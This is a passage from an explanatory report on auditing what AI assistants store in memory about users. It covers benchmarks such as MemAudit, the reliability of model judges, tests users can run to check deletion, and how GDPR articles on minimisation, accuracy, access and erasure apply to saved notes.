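| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 72% | 24% | 42% | 42% |

Gemini wrote the best notes of the three but gave the fewest correct answers, largely because it declined to answer so often. Judging memory by the answers alone would have ranked it last instead of first. On average, 84.1% of deletions by open-weight models and 78.1% of those by proprietary models were wrong, so an audit of deletion has to look for notes that were wrongly removed as well as notes that were wrongly kept.

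The low figures for needed notes are less alarming because the reference memory holds about 324 notes per history, or roughly 19 per conversation, and few people would want an assistant to write that much down. Tao and colleagues measure whether a model stores what the reference contains, not whether a user would welcome it.

*MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark earlier called MemProbe, tests what an assistant's memory reveals about a user. It gives each of 50 simulated users 31 hidden facts and uses everyday tasks that might bring the facts out without naming them. In one task, a user asks whether to pay off a loan early, and his replies show that he won't let his emergency savings fall below a few months' expenses. A model then tries to reconstruct each hidden fact from the assistant's memory, and another model scores each reconstruction from 0 to 1.

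Even an assistant with no memory completed 99.9% of the tasks, so task success is almost no evidence of what an assistant has stored. For three of the systems, the model scored 0.61 to 0.62 when it could read the whole store, but only 0.47 to 0.54 when it was limited to the five notes that each system's own search returned. A privacy auditor should therefore read the whole store where possible, because a fact can be in memory even if ordinary questions don't bring it up.

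MemAudit treats every recovered fact as a success. An auditor could instead list facts that users wanted left out and count each recovery as a failure. The system that stored every message, which scored highest for the whole store, would then do worst.

The method also needs a check that the user disclosed the fact. People reviewed 30 cases that a model had attributed to memory errors and confirmed the disclosure in only 22. In the other eight, the memory system may have had nothing to save.

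Language models can judge far more notes than people can, but the score depends heavily on how much discretion the models have. Johnson and colleagues tested AIM on 672 invented interactions. With GPT-5.4 mini, AIM chose exactly the expected operations 58.8% of the time. The score rose to 70.5% when the researchers allowed for earlier mistakes, for example by accepting an addition where the system had never saved the note it was supposed to update. It rose to 89.5% when a model judge could also accept choices it considered "defensible", which meant that about two-thirds of the remaining errors were counted as correct.

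Some of that leniency is fair because a message can be ambiguous, but "defensible" is a poor standard for judging forbidden saves. It is better to ask the judge a narrow question, such as whether a note states a health condition that the user did not ask the assistant to remember, and to publish the strict score alongside any lenient one.

People need to check an AI judge's verdicts even when the question is narrow. Tao and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts on 5,935 answers with people's and found 86.5% agreement. The model failed to accept 18% of the answers that people accepted, and it accepted 11% of those they rejected. If a judge had the same error rates at spotting forbidden saves, and 1,000 cases contained ten of them, it would catch about eight and wrongly flag more than 100 other cases. A person would have to review the flagged cases and a sample of the rest.

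Donated ChatGPT data avoids the artificiality of these benchmarks, but the researchers who analysed it did not ask the donors which notes they wanted. The companies are best placed to combine real conversations, full access to memory and users' opinions, but most of what they have published is about other things. For example, OpenAI's three tests of dreaming score only the assistant's answers.

Anthropic says on its help page that it evaluates memory, but gives no results there. When it extended memory to more users in 2025, it said it had tested whether the feature would reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or help people get around safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025). Those tests concern how Claude behaves once it has memories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on mental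 health, political bias and hidden instructions in web pages, but its table of contents lists none on what Claude saves about users. Results on what Claude saves might fit better in a separate report on memory, because a system card describes a model and memory also depends on the product built around it.

### What can users check for themselves?

Most people in the FENCE study did not find the memory controls without help. Those who looked for proof that the assistant had forgotten something often got conflicting signals. One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number and, after it confirmed, immediately asked for the number again. The assistant said it did not remember, but the number was still visible higher up in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." Another deleted both the memories and the conversation to "cover my bases" but was still unsure whether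 the assistant could use what it had read.

Asking again in the same chat is a poor test of whether a conversation is protected, because the assistant can still read the earlier messages. A different participant suggested a better test to Xu and colleagues, which is to open a new chat and ask about both a protected conversation and an ordinary one that acts as a control. If the assistant recalls only the ordinary conversation, the protection has probably worked. If it recalls neither, the user learns very little, because the assistant may not have searched its memory.

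A user can test deletion in the same way with two harmless but unusual facts, such as the names of two imaginary goldfish. She asks the assistant to remember both, deletes one along with any chat that mentions it, and asks about both in a new chat after the deletion period has passed. The test can't prove that the deleted fact is gone from the company's systems, because a model can fail to mention something it has stored.

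Reading the memory summary is easier, but the summary can omit a good deal. OpenAI warns on its help page that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary" or drawn from sources that aren't displayed individually, but it doesn't explain there what makes a detail unsuitable. A user who sees no mention of her illness therefore can't conclude that ChatGPT has forgotten it. Jarin and colleagues found such gaps in practice.

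Claude's users have more information to check, because Anthropic says that Claude's settings list everything it remembers and that data exports include all memory data. Users could easily check one against the other. But on workplace accounts, Anthropic does not log individual members' edits to their memories. If a note is missing, an employer's auditor can't tell from the log whether Claude never wrote it or the employee deleted it.

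Xu and colleagues want users to be able to inspect a record of each decision, showing the text that triggered a rule, the category and what happened to the memory. They want software to produce this record rather than the model, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be plausible but wrong. However, a log of blocked remarks about health would itself store health information. The log could link to the original message instead of copying it, so that the text disappears when the user deletes the chat.

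### What the law adds

An auditor in Europe can also test memory against the GDPR. Saved notes are easier to check this way than a model's weights. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article for the law firm ZwillGen, point out that an application usually keeps the notes in searchable storage, much like a conventional database of personal information. Duties on access, correction, deletion and security may therefore apply to them in a fairly ordinary way.

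The data minimisation rule in Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose it is used for. If that purpose is "personalisation", it could justify almost any note. An auditor can make the test stricter by removing notes and checking whether the assistant's answers get worse. If a note about a user's divorce hasn't improved any answers in a year, the company will struggle to explain why it was necessary.

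**Accuracy.** The same article requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and Article 16 gives people a right to have mistakes corrected. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The assistant then wrongly infers that the user is no longer allergic. They also note that California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so an assistant's inferences about someone can be regulated like what the person said.

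For each note about health, religion or another special category of data under Article 9 of the GDPR, the auditor looks for an exception that covers it, such as explicit consent. A setting that the user turned on for sensitive topics is better evidence of consent than a general setting that was on by default. The auditor should also check notes that only hint at a special category, since Article 9 can cover those too.

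Article 15 gives people the right to a copy of their personal data. Volunteers can request theirs and compare it with what the assistant recalls about them in a new chat. If the assistant recalls a fact that is missing from the copy, the auditor can ask the company to explain that discrepancy. These requests may also help auditors study ChatGPT's newer memory, since the right does not depend on what the company includes in its download tool.

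Article 17 lets people have their data deleted in some cases, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on, with exceptions. The auditor should check everywhere the fact might remain, including summaries and memories that came from a deleted chat.

Lawmakers did not write these duties with assistants' memory in mind. Xu and colleagues argue that data minimisation, protection by default and the right to erasure are a strong basis for limiting what an assistant keeps, but that these principles don't specify how it should turn a conversation into lasting memory. A legal check also can't replace users' judgments. Maya may dislike the note about her knee even though she validly consented to notes about her health, and she may be happy with a note about her friend's illness that has no legal basis.
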